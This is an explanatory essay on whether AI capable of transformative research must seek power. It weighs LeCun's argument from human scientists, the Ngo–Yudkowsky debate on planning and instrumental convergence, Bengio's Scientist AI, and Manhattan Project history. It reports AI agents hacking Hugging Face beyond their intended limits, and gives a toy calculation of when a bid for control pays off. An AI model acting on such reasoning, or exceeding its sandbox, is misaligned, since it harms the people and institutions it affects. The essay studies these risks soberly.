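# Human Scientists as Evidence That Research Capability Need Not Be Dangerous

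## The argument from human scientists

The argument from human scientists is that an AI system could be capable of world-changing research without trying to take over the world. Its evidence is that highly able human researchers changed the world by working out nuclear physics, molecular biology and computing, and hardly any of them tried to take it over. The argument is part of a wider dispute over whether very capable AI would lead to takeover, meaning that one person, group or AI system gains control that others can no longer reverse.

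The founders of modern AI disagree about this. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, expects AI systems to seek more control. He proposes giving them something like a mother's instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover are confusing being clever with wanting to rule, and scientists are his favourite example of clever people who don't want to rule.

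### LeCun's version

The best-known statement of the argument dates from October 2023, when LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). He said this was true even among humans, because if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither.

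This argument works well against the view that intelligence always brings a desire for power, since one clear counterexample refutes that view. But LeCun concludes more than the argument supports. Many people badly want wealth and power and never get them, so Einstein's lack of power is evidence about his desires only if he could have had power (and he was involved in politics).

LeCun had already set out the reasoning behind the remark in 2019, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence happened to help our primate ancestors gain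 social rank, so people now have trouble separating the two. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, Zador and LeCun conclude that these systems have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun draw part of their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suspect testosterone does. This is a decent argument that the urge to dominate doesn't come from intelligence, but a mind might not need that urge to end up in a struggle for control. According to the same essay, male orangutans live largely alone and still occasionally fight over females, so animals that want the same thing can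 fight even without a hierarchy.

In a social media post described in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun also wrote that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that people will design AI to be like the "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In January 2024 he told TIME that many very smart people, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss. He said that evolution hardwired the drive for domination into some humans because humans are a social species with a hierarchy, and that orangutans lack it because it would be useless to them.

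LeCun's interviewer, Billy Perrigo, raised two objections that have persisted. First, people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power, so it is little comfort that most clever people lack that urge. Second, humans are the dominant species, while orangutans are not. LeCun's examples compare people with other people, whose abilities are fairly similar. Between species, the gap is larger, and people decide what happens to orangutans' forests for the sake of timber and palm oil, without any wish to dominate orangutans. LeCun replied that people will set AI's goals, that nobody would buy an AI with a goal of dominating, and that if someone built one anyway, smarter and better-behaved AI would stop it, much as police and armies stop dangerous people.

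By 2026 LeCun had come to base his reassurance on the role he expects people to keep. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in *Daedalus*, he still compares AI to staff. He says it will work like a team of diligent research assistants, and that even if its members are better scientists than the people who direct them, "we will still be their boss". He likens the relationship to that of a PhD adviser and a student, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous one day. He does not mention Einstein or the claim that intelligence and dominance are unrelated, and he says little about what the AI would want.

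There is some strain in this. In the same conversation LeCun explains how to get breakthroughs out of human researchers: hire the best, give them the means, and get out of their way. A manager who heeds that advice with AI researchers is a boss mainly in name. (James Manyika, a Google executive, asked whether people should then do the same with the best AI systems. LeCun answered that this would make sense only if the field already had all its main ideas, which he doubts. He did not take up the matter of control.)

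LeCun's confidence depends heavily on how AI is designed. The Decoder reported in August 2025 that he wants to build AI that can act only to achieve specific goals within strict guardrails, including empathy and subservience to humans, and that he regards these hard-coded goals as the counterpart of animal instincts. In the 2023 interview, according to the Financial Times, he spoke of encoding "moral character" into AI systems as people enact laws to govern human behaviour. So on LeCun's own account, somebody has to build the restraint in, and Einstein's life is not evidence that engineers know how to do that.

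### Goals, planning and power

Four ideas from the theory of AI risk are needed to see where LeCun and his critics actually part.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it favours. A thermostat barely qualifies, a chess program is an agent within its game, and a person is one nearly all day. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it is conscious or has feelings.

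*Consequentialist planning* is searching through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen outcome. (The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism.) In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun describes a planner with a world model, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. Someone specifies a target state $s^*$, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}$ whose predicted end state $s_T$ is as close as possible to $s^*$. He says people do this constantly, and he thinks AI for science needs it too. The target might be a catalyst that separates hydrogen from oxygen, and the actions might be changes to a molecule.

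The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so a brilliant mind might care only about elephants, catalysts, or stamps. Zador and LeCun make nearly the same claim when they write that intelligence supplies the means and leaves the goal open. People who worry about AI takeover also accept the thesis, but they draw the opposite lesson from it, because it implies that intelligence doesn't bring kind goals any more than it brings domineering ones.

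*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means are useful for many different goals. An AI agent whose only aim is to find a particular catalyst would find it sooner with more computing power and laboratory time. Money and access to other people's data would also help, and the search would stop if its operators switched it off or gave it another project. An agent that plans far enough ahead, with a wide enough choice of actions, may therefore plan to get resources and avoid interference, although nobody gave it a desire for either. Power-seeking, in the sense of trying to gain control over resources, people or institutions, can be an end in itself, but here it is a means to another goal.

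LeCun's argument about evolution is about seeking power as an end. He may well be right that AI systems lack the pleasure primates take in rank, but that would not make the catalyst agent any safer. A limit on its actions or on how far ahead it plans would. An agent that can only pick which of five hundred compounds to test next cannot plan to acquire a second laboratory. This is roughly the purpose of LeCun's guardrails, and his position can fairly be read as a bet that engineers can set such limits without crippling the research.

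In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told a reporter that he had no concerns about the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. This diagnosis is plausible, but if the agents were only doing their task when they broke into another company's systems, then the absence of any urge to dominate did not keep them within the limits their makers intended.

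Whether AI can do advanced research without being dangerous matters in practice. Many of the hopes people have for AI, including cures for chronic diseases and better energy storage (both on LeCun's list), depend on research that humans have not managed alone. Some AI developers also hope to use AI to work out how to make later, stronger AI safe. If any system able to do such work must also be a dangerous agent, there is no safe stage at which to use AI for it. But if a system can have the ability without the danger, there may be a period in which people can get transformative research from AI without risking takeover, and it makes sense to ask how to reach that period and how long it would last. Human scientists are the only long record of minds that do such research.

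### Three versions of the argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some people have been able to do transformative research, meaning research that changes the world on the scale of nuclear physics, molecular biology or computing.
2. Almost none of them seized power or tried to.
3. So the abilities that such research calls for do not by themselves make a mind try to seize power.
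4. AI systems with comparable abilities will resemble those people in whatever made them refrain.
5. So AI systems able to do transformative research will ordinarily not try to seize power.

Steps 1 to 3 support only the *possibility claim*, that minds that do transformative research without seizing power can exist. One good case is enough to establish it. A case is more useful, though, if the person had a real chance at power and passed it up because of inner restraint, which includes values, conscience, the wish for approval and modest ambitions. Outer restraint includes laws, colleagues, dependence on others, limited abilities and death. If only outer restraint kept a physicist harmless, the example still supports the possibility claim but gives little reassurance about an AI system that those limits do not bind. Step 3 would also be in doubt, because a physicist with the same abilities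 and a better opportunity might have tried to seize power.

The *default claim* is the conclusion in step 5, that AI built to do research will ordinarily turn out like the scientists. LeCun needs this claim to dismiss the risk. The argument depends on step 4, which a defender can support in two ways. One is to find out why scientists refrained and then show that the usual ways of building AI reproduce the cause. The other is to set aside the human case and observe AI systems that do research, particularly in situations where grabbing resources or evading oversight would have helped them finish the job. LeCun's guardrails don't fit either approach very well. They would support a narrower claim about AI built with those guardrails, and only after someone had shown that the guardrails work.

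The *selection claim* is that AI should be safer than people because evolution selected people for gaining power and not for doing science. Zador and LeCun come close to making it in their essay, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has defended it for his own reasons. If the claim is right, human scientists are an unfavourable sample, because their ancestors competed for rank over millions of years and they can still do physics without trying to rule anyone. A system that developers train for physics should do better. Defenders of the claim have to show that human power-seeking comes mostly from inherited drives rather than from planning in pursuit of other goals, and that training does not reintroduce something similar to those drives. Training may do so, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition, and then reward many systems for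 finishing tasks, which can favour acquiring whatever the task requires.

The possibility claim is by far the easiest to defend. It is only the claim that danger is not inevitable, so even someone who expects most research AI to be dangerous can accept it. It gives engineers reason to think that safe research AI is possible, but no estimate of how often their attempts to build it will succeed.

### Testing the analogy

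Step 4 is an argument from analogy. The usual way to test such an argument is to list the similarities that matter to its conclusion, then check whether each difference affects that conclusion.

Suppose a drug clears a bacterial infection in mice, and a doctor wants to know whether it will do the same in people. The relevant similarities are that the bacterium is the same and that the drug attacks a part of it that neither mouse nor human cells have. It is irrelevant that mice have tails, but people weigh nearly three thousand times as much, which changes the dose. If the human liver turns the drug into a poison and the mouse liver does not, that single difference outweighs all the similarities, and the doctor would never find it by listing more of them. The doctor also has to know how the drug works to tell which similarities matter.

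Scientists and AI systems can both form hypotheses, design experiments and learn from the same literature, and both mostly work on problems that someone else is paying for. The difference between silicon and neurons can be treated as irrelevant unless someone shows that it affects motives. AI's lack of an evolutionary past is relevant, and if Zador and LeCun are right, it counts in AI's favour. Differences in outside restraint also matter. If scientists behaved well because they needed colleagues and could go to prison, then an AI system that needs no colleagues and cannot be imprisoned is not a comparable case.

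Unlike human scientists, AI models can be copied. Scientists vary, so the few ambitious ones work among thousands who are not ambitious and can notice and resist them. A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model, all with the same dispositions from training. If that model would seek power under some condition, a great many of its copies would probably do so when the condition arose, and few would raise the alarm.

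## Whether scientific thinking already contains the planning that makes an agent dangerous

Step 4 of the argument, that research AI will resemble human scientists in whatever made them refrain, could fail regardless of scientists' characters if good research consists largely of consequentialist planning. A system good enough to transform physics would then also be good at working out how to get money, computing power and control. Probably the most detailed argument about this was a written debate on Discord in September 2021 between Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated, and the transcript was later published.

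Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument. His replies depend on what the other person doubts, and he had said little about planning until people began to dispute it.

Yudkowsky also required a safe AI to be able to do a great deal. He expected that once a few groups could build very powerful AI, somebody would destroy the world with it within about two years unless someone first used such a system to prevent this, in what he called a pivotal act. Whenever Ngo described a safer kind of AI, Yudkowsky asked whether it could do anything so drastic, and several times he granted that the system might be fairly safe but said it would be too weak. The possibility claim requires only transformative research without a takeover, so some of what Yudkowsky conceded in passing matters more here than it did to him.

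### Why a scientist might be easier to build than a conqueror

Ngo argued that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at seeking power. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh physical environment, and their social groups rewarded people who gained power over others. He also pointed to the genetic bottleneck. A genome is far too small to hold what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, and evolution favoured people who could pick up new tasks and pursue them on their own. Developers put knowledge into a neural network directly through training, so it doesn't have this bottleneck. Yudkowsky called it indisputable that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic.

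Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which knew a lot and could reason a little but became incoherent over long runs.

The selection claim has two parts, one about ability and one about motives. Ngo claims that training an AI for research will improve its research skill faster than its skill at conquest. If so, there will be a period in which AI does superhuman science but is still bad at seizing power, whatever it wants. He also claims that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, though he agreed that this is not the only reason. An AI without that evolutionary history might never want to take over the world.

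Yudkowsky replied that he broadly agreed that the claim about ability was literally true. But he thought that as long as Ngo did not know what scientific ability and the ability to conquer have in common, he would keep overestimating how far anyone could push the first without getting the second. On motives, he replied that removing five reasons for trouble doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. He thought an AI with the general ability of a dull human, trained only in areas like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

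Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, because those who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

Ngo's reasons all concern differences between evolution and AI training, so they hold only while those differences last. He acknowledged this, saying he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments, where they learn by trial and error with rewards for reaching an outcome, before they could reason. Language models did learn to reason without it, but according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the leading companies now concentrate on building general-purpose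 agents that plan and pursue goals on their own. An AI scientist trained to be such an agent faces some of the pressures that Ngo hoped it would escape.

### Red cars, blue cars and handaxes

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue cars with little or no change, even if it never saw one in training. Developers might teach it to refuse blue cars, but they can't easily keep it from having the ability. He made the same point about research and conquest, saying that both are done by consequentialist planning. In LeCun's planner, for example, someone could change the target state from a new catalyst to a full bank account without changing the model of the world or the search procedure.

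Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward an AI trained to design nanomachines would get from modelling humans, compared with getting better at designing nanomachines. If the answer is very little, training should not push it towards understanding and manipulating people.

Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't get their abilities that way either. None of our ancestors had more children because they could build nuclear reactors. Selection favoured people who chipped good flint handaxes and schemed well against their neighbours, and the same genes later enabled people to build reactors. He suggested that human brains might have learned to model other people in order to outwit them, then become more general by modelling themselves, all while the species lived on the same savannah under the same selection pressures. Ngo thought this explanation depended on the genetic bottleneck, which forces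 each generation to learn everything afresh.

Both men relied on the fact that humans can do science even though evolution barely selected for it. This doesn't settle the matter in favor of either of them. It shows that skill at toolmaking and scheming can turn into skill at physics, and the reverse is plausible. But our ancestors faced a wide mixture of problems, including other clever people, and that mixture may have been what made their abilities so general. A system trained only on equations would have had nothing like it, while one trained on most of what people have written would have had a good deal of it.

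Yudkowsky asked whether an AI might design nanomachines as a beaver builds dams, with specialised learning abilities and no general one. He answered that it perhaps could, but not by default, and that he didn't know how to build one. He added that no animal with specialised instincts has ever smelted iron, however useful iron claws might be. His answer helps the case that such an AI is possible, but gives almost no support to the claim that it would arise by default.

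Ngo complained that Yudkowsky put too much trust in one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky thought people kept inventing slightly different designs because they had not grasped the principle that ruled all of them out, like inventors of perpetual-motion machines. Scott Alexander takes up the comparison in his review of the exchange, Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review*, describing an inventor who adds a few more pulleys and a waterwheel after someone debunks his scheme. The comparison is fair only if there is a law for minds as firm as the conservation of energy is for machines, and Ngo doubted that there is one.

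The closest Yudkowsky came to offering such a law was a family of results he calls coherence theorems. Suppose somebody buys an item for five apples, sells it for two oranges and then swaps the oranges for four apples. He ends up an apple short. An agent that avoids losses like this behaves as if it had consistent preferences, and Yudkowsky argued that training for hard tasks pushes a system towards such behaviour. Soares, in his notes on the debate, compared a plan whose parts work together to a laser, and pointed out that the theorems don't determine where the laser points. They don't determine how far it reaches either. An agent can consistently prefer to finish an experiment and then stop, so getting from consistent preferences to a wish for control takes a further argument about what the agent prefers.

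### What science demands beyond proofs

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But he thought that a fairly shallow system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising a huge number of patterns from practice against itself, with a separate search program directing it, as in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero. He expected theorem-provers to take longer than most other systems to become capable of taking over the world.

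He said science is more complicated than proving theorems, and Ngo and Yudkowsky listed the differences. A computer can check a proof, but people must understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model it. On many understandings of science, it also has to design experiments. Yudkowsky said this is planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

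A standard formula from statistics makes the point concrete. Let $T$ be the unknown true theory and $H$ the scientist's uncertainty about it, in bits. The expected information from an experiment $e$ with possible outcomes $y$ is

$$I(e) = H(T) - \sum_y p(y \mid e)\, H(T \mid y, e).$$

Suppose a scientist thinks two theories are equally likely and can run one of two experiments to test them. In experiment A, a detector lights up with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.1 if the second is. In experiment B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Experiment A yields about 0.53 bits of information on average about which theory is true, and experiment B about 0.03, so she should run A. Choosing A this way involves comparing possible actions by their predicted consequences, which is consequentialist planning as defined earlier.

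The scientist was planning, but on a small scale, because she had only two options and judged them only by what she would learn. The trouble begins when the list grows to include options such as "persuade the director to close the rival project and give us its detector". That option may well score higher than either experiment, and nothing in the formula counts against it. So designing experiments requires planning, but an agent that can only choose among compounds or detector settings remains limited.

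Yudkowsky similarly thought that an AI that only analyses data others have collected, such as the output of a particle collider, would be more dangerous than a theorem-prover and perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. Ngo thought that influence on the world was a matter of degree, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the machinery behind it. As an analogy, he said that in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been about as hard as making a million.

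Ngo then described an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would understand the data very well, but if people ran it for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to keep track for that long. Yudkowsky countered with Transformer-XL, a language model whose developers, as he remembered it, trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. This tenfold stretch did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, but it would not have surprised Yudkowsky. A hundredfold stretch would take Ngo's scientist from one-day experiments to projects of about three months. A ten-year research programme would require a stretch of more than 3,600-fold, but a bid for control might not need ten years.

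### Two models of discovery

In a later conversation from the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to how scientists make discoveries, and Ngo described two models. In the first, discovery takes effort, and the scientist has to be very goal-directed in choosing and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from a part of the mind that matches patterns and has little connection to the insights' consequences in the world.

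If discovery is effortful, systems that only match patterns will stall when a problem calls for new questions. AI will then get better at science largely by getting better at pursuing goals, and any period of safe but brilliant research AI will be short. If discovery depends on insight, AI could surpass Einstein by knowing more and seeing more patterns while people decide what it should work on. An AI that made a major discovery with little planning of its own would be evidence that discovery depends on insight.

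Yudkowsky replied that the effortful model is true and the insight model false. He compared Ngo to someone who can't see inside a watch and might think its minute and second hands move for unrelated reasons. He said that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in the right places, and that past successes and failures had trained any intuition that guided them, just as people who walk without planning each step learned to walk by falling over.

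Ngo agreed that the effortful model is probably truer of human scientists, but he suggested that AI might differ. Science may take people so much effort because evolution never made them good at it. Evolution did make people good at physical movement, and there the better comparison is a coach and a player. The coach says what to practise, and nearly all the work happens in the player's practised reflexes. An AI trained as hard for science as evolution trained people for movement might be like the player. It would still need a coach, and if the coach is a human scientist, the planning stays with a person with ordinary human ambitions and limits.

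Yudkowsky doubted that practised reflexes would be enough. Asked what inventing nanotechnology would require, he listed throwing away generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. He asked why a system that could do all this in unfamiliar areas would not notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. He admitted that he couldn't rule out a skilful scientist that thinks ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he didn't expect systems like GPT-3 to write correct science papers soon.

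Neither of them had much evidence for his model beyond introspection and analogy. Yudkowsky's point about trained intuition is good, but it shows only that goals shaped the intuition in the past. A chess program that picks moves without searching ahead got its skill from millions of games played to win, and that doesn't give it goals outside chess.

### Ambition is planning too

Human scientists seem to use a good deal of agency in their work, although the discussion so far has treated them as a possible example of research without much of it. A scientist who starts a ten-year programme to find the cause of a disease chooses an outcome and works backwards from it. She applies for grants, hires students, gets time on scarce equipment, argues against a rival who wants the same money and tries to keep her department from closing the laboratory. Her admirable goal doesn't make her less of an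 agent. She seeks resources and protection from interference, which the theory of instrumental convergence predicts an AI would also seek.

Yudkowsky gave John von Neumann as an example. Von Neumann was a mathematician who contributed to quantum theory, game theory and computing, and advised the American government on weapons. Yudkowsky said he was not a "hypernerd" who put all his intelligence into technical subjects and never formed opinions about politics. Von Neumann also helped develop the theory of utility functions, the mathematics of consistent preferences. Yudkowsky thought that people have many quirks that keep them from planning consistently, and that these begin to fade towards the level of an Einstein or a von Neumann. Ngo answered that if even roughly human-level planners have so many quirks, it is less unlikely that early AI systems will have them too.

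The von Neumann example is weaker than it looks, because having opinions about politics is very different from trying to take over a country. Ngo would also predict von Neumann's wide interests, because he thinks all human brains are general-purpose learners with a long history of social rivalry. One person's case can't show whether that breadth came from his scientific ability or from being human.

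Still, I think the objection that human ambition is itself agentic defeats one use of the human example. Scientists plan constantly, so they aren't evidence that research can be done without planning. But they may be evidence that an agent can pursue a difficult goal for decades, accumulate resources and defend its work without trying to take control of everything. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in business. He said he had trouble understanding why almost all chief executives take their profits and go home without greater ambitions, because he isn't like that himself, but that rich people seem to prefer not to rock the boat.

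A pattern-matcher would be safe because it had no goals, but a human scientist has both planning ability and resources. A defender of the argument therefore has to show what limits how she uses them, whether inner restraint, outer restraint or the size of her goal.

### Wanting power and needing it

People disagree partly because they mean different things by an AI that wants power. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes goals in the sense of the built-in drives of evolved creatures, which Zador and LeCun also described, from goals in the sense of the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. He points out that a chatbot will sit idle forever if nobody talks to it. The engineer Eric Drexler takes a similar view. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he writes that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their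 intuitions about what intelligence must be like. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* treats this rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking.

That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to enjoy ruling, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need an AI with drives. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips in the future. If seizing a factory leads to more paperclips, the machine will emit the output that does so. In his view, the danger comes from the strength of the search, not from feelings about power. He and Soares take much the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on the book, they grant that AI has no wants but think people can still reason about it as though it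 did.

The investor Jaan Tallinn, who was following the debate, suggested that differences between men and women might bear on the selection claim, much as Zador and LeCun used elephants. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for "nonsmart reasons", but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. He accepted that inherited drives exist but denied that removing them would be enough to make an agent safe.

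There is a gap in this reasoning too. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to separate the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that very capable agents will actually pursue it. A scientist shows why the difference matters. Say she has probability $q$ of finishing her project by ordinary means. If she makes a bid for control, it succeeds with probability $s$, after which she finishes the project with probability $r$. If the bid fails, she loses everything. Considering only the project, the bid is worth making when

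$$s \cdot r > q.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, control would help her a lot, but she would need better than a 55% chance of seizing it for the attempt to be worthwhile. A real scientist's chance is perhaps one in a thousand or far less, so she applies for another grant instead. An AI with the same goal and a 70% chance of success would do better by trying to seize control.

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out conscience. It does show that ordinary behaviour in human scientists is compatible with goals that would be dangerous in a more powerful agent. It also shows one way an agent could be safe without being weak. If the project is modest enough that $q$ is already 0.95, no bid for control is worth making in this example, however likely it is to succeed, because $r$ is only 0.9. An agent that can nearly always reach its goals by permitted means has little reason to look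 for other means. Unfortunately, transformative research is nearly the opposite case, since nobody knows in advance how to do it and extra resources nearly always help.

### A scientist without ambitions

Bengio considers agents dangerous enough to look for a way of doing research without them, and he and his colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI. The idea of an AI that advises but does not act is older. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI, and argued that a tool should be the default picture.

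"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions a system can take). It gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be extremely intelligent but has no affordances. A working scientist has plenty of all three properties. The Scientist AI that the paper proposes would be intelligent but have no goals.

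The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Someone might ask how likely it is that a certain protein causes a disease, then ask for the reasons behind each step of the explanation. Developers would train the system to get these probabilities right. Bengio and colleagues say this training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may find more harmful ways to exploit the error as it gets more computing power.

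They also try to stop the Scientist AI from steering the world through its answers. An election forecast can change the result, and a system that learned this might pick self-fulfilling forecasts. So they would have it answer as if it didn't exist or had no influence. They argue that experiments don't need an agent either, because people can use the system's probabilities to design them. With the formula above, the Scientist AI would supply the probability of each outcome, a simple program would pick the experiment with the highest expected information, and people would decide whether to run it.

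Despite its name, the Scientist AI is very unlike a human scientist. Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from a "platonic and idealized version of a scientist". Real scientists choose their own problems, care who gets the credit and spend years trying to make a project succeed. No human has done research the way the Scientist AI would, so the history of science can't show that it would work. If it did work, it would establish the possibility claim for AI without help from human examples.

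The most serious objection is that someone could easily turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A user could ask what to do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Yudkowsky made nearly the same point to Ngo in 2021, when Ngo described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky said such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but would become the dangerous kind if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical problem. Its abilities would be the same, so its safety would depend on how people used it.

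People would also have strong reasons to turn advisory systems into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems that only advise will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn how to learn. This seems likely in research, where a laboratory that waits for a person to approve each experiment will be slower than a competitor that doesn't.

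The design is still useful, because a system that becomes dangerous only when somebody deliberately puts it in a loop is better than one that becomes dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues present the Scientist AI as protection against accidents. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They rely on security measures and laws to guard against deliberate misuse. A physicist would have to be persuaded to use her abilities to seize power, and might refuse or report the request, whereas a Scientist AI with its guardrails removed would answer the questions it was given.

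## What scientists did with the power their work gave them

Step 2 of the argument is the historical claim that almost nobody who did transformative research seized power or tried to. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the hardest test because no other group of researchers has created so much destructive power so quickly. Many of its scientists also wrote down at the time what they wanted to happen to the bomb.

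### Who held the bomb

The physicists who developed the atomic bomb never controlled it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, asked President Harry Truman for restraint. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) acknowledged that the Army held the bombs and that the decision to use them was the president's.

Few people had a better claim than Leo Szilard to a say over the atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he developed the idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Einstein, that encouraged the American government to build the bomb. Einstein, LeCun's example of a brilliant man without power, therefore helped to start the project, but by 1945 neither he nor Szilard could stop it.

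In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, had already tried to change the government's mind. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but no longer could because the danger was so much greater. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, before using it in the war. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in any American proposal to ban the weapon, and that an arms race would follow. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb four years later.

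Five days after Franck's committee finished, four of the project's most senior scientists gave the opposite advice. They were Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who formed the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Three of the eight committee members listed by the Nuclear Museum, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, were scientists or engineers who had gone into administration.

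The two groups disagreed about using the atomic bomb on Japan, but neither claimed special authority on policy. Franck and colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy. Compton and colleagues wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights in atomic energy and no special competence in the political problems it raised.

In July the chemist Farrington Daniels polled 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory on what they would do with the bomb. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave them five options:

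- 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.
- 69 wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use.
- 39 wanted an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, followed by the same chance.
- 16 wanted a public demonstration and no military use.
- 3 wanted to keep the whole development as secret as possible and not use it in the war.

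The second option is vague, since bombing a city could count as a military demonstration. But only 15% were content to decide on military effectiveness alone.

Szilard and 69 others signed his petition, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who did not pass it on to the Secretary of War's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman ever saw it. At Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Few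 of the signers kept working on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others objected on moral grounds.

These scientists fit step 2 well. They argued, voted and petitioned, and when they lost they did not sabotage anything or try to hold on to the bomb. But the episode is weak evidence of what they would have done with a real choice, because only the Army had guards, money and censors.

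### Staying and leaving

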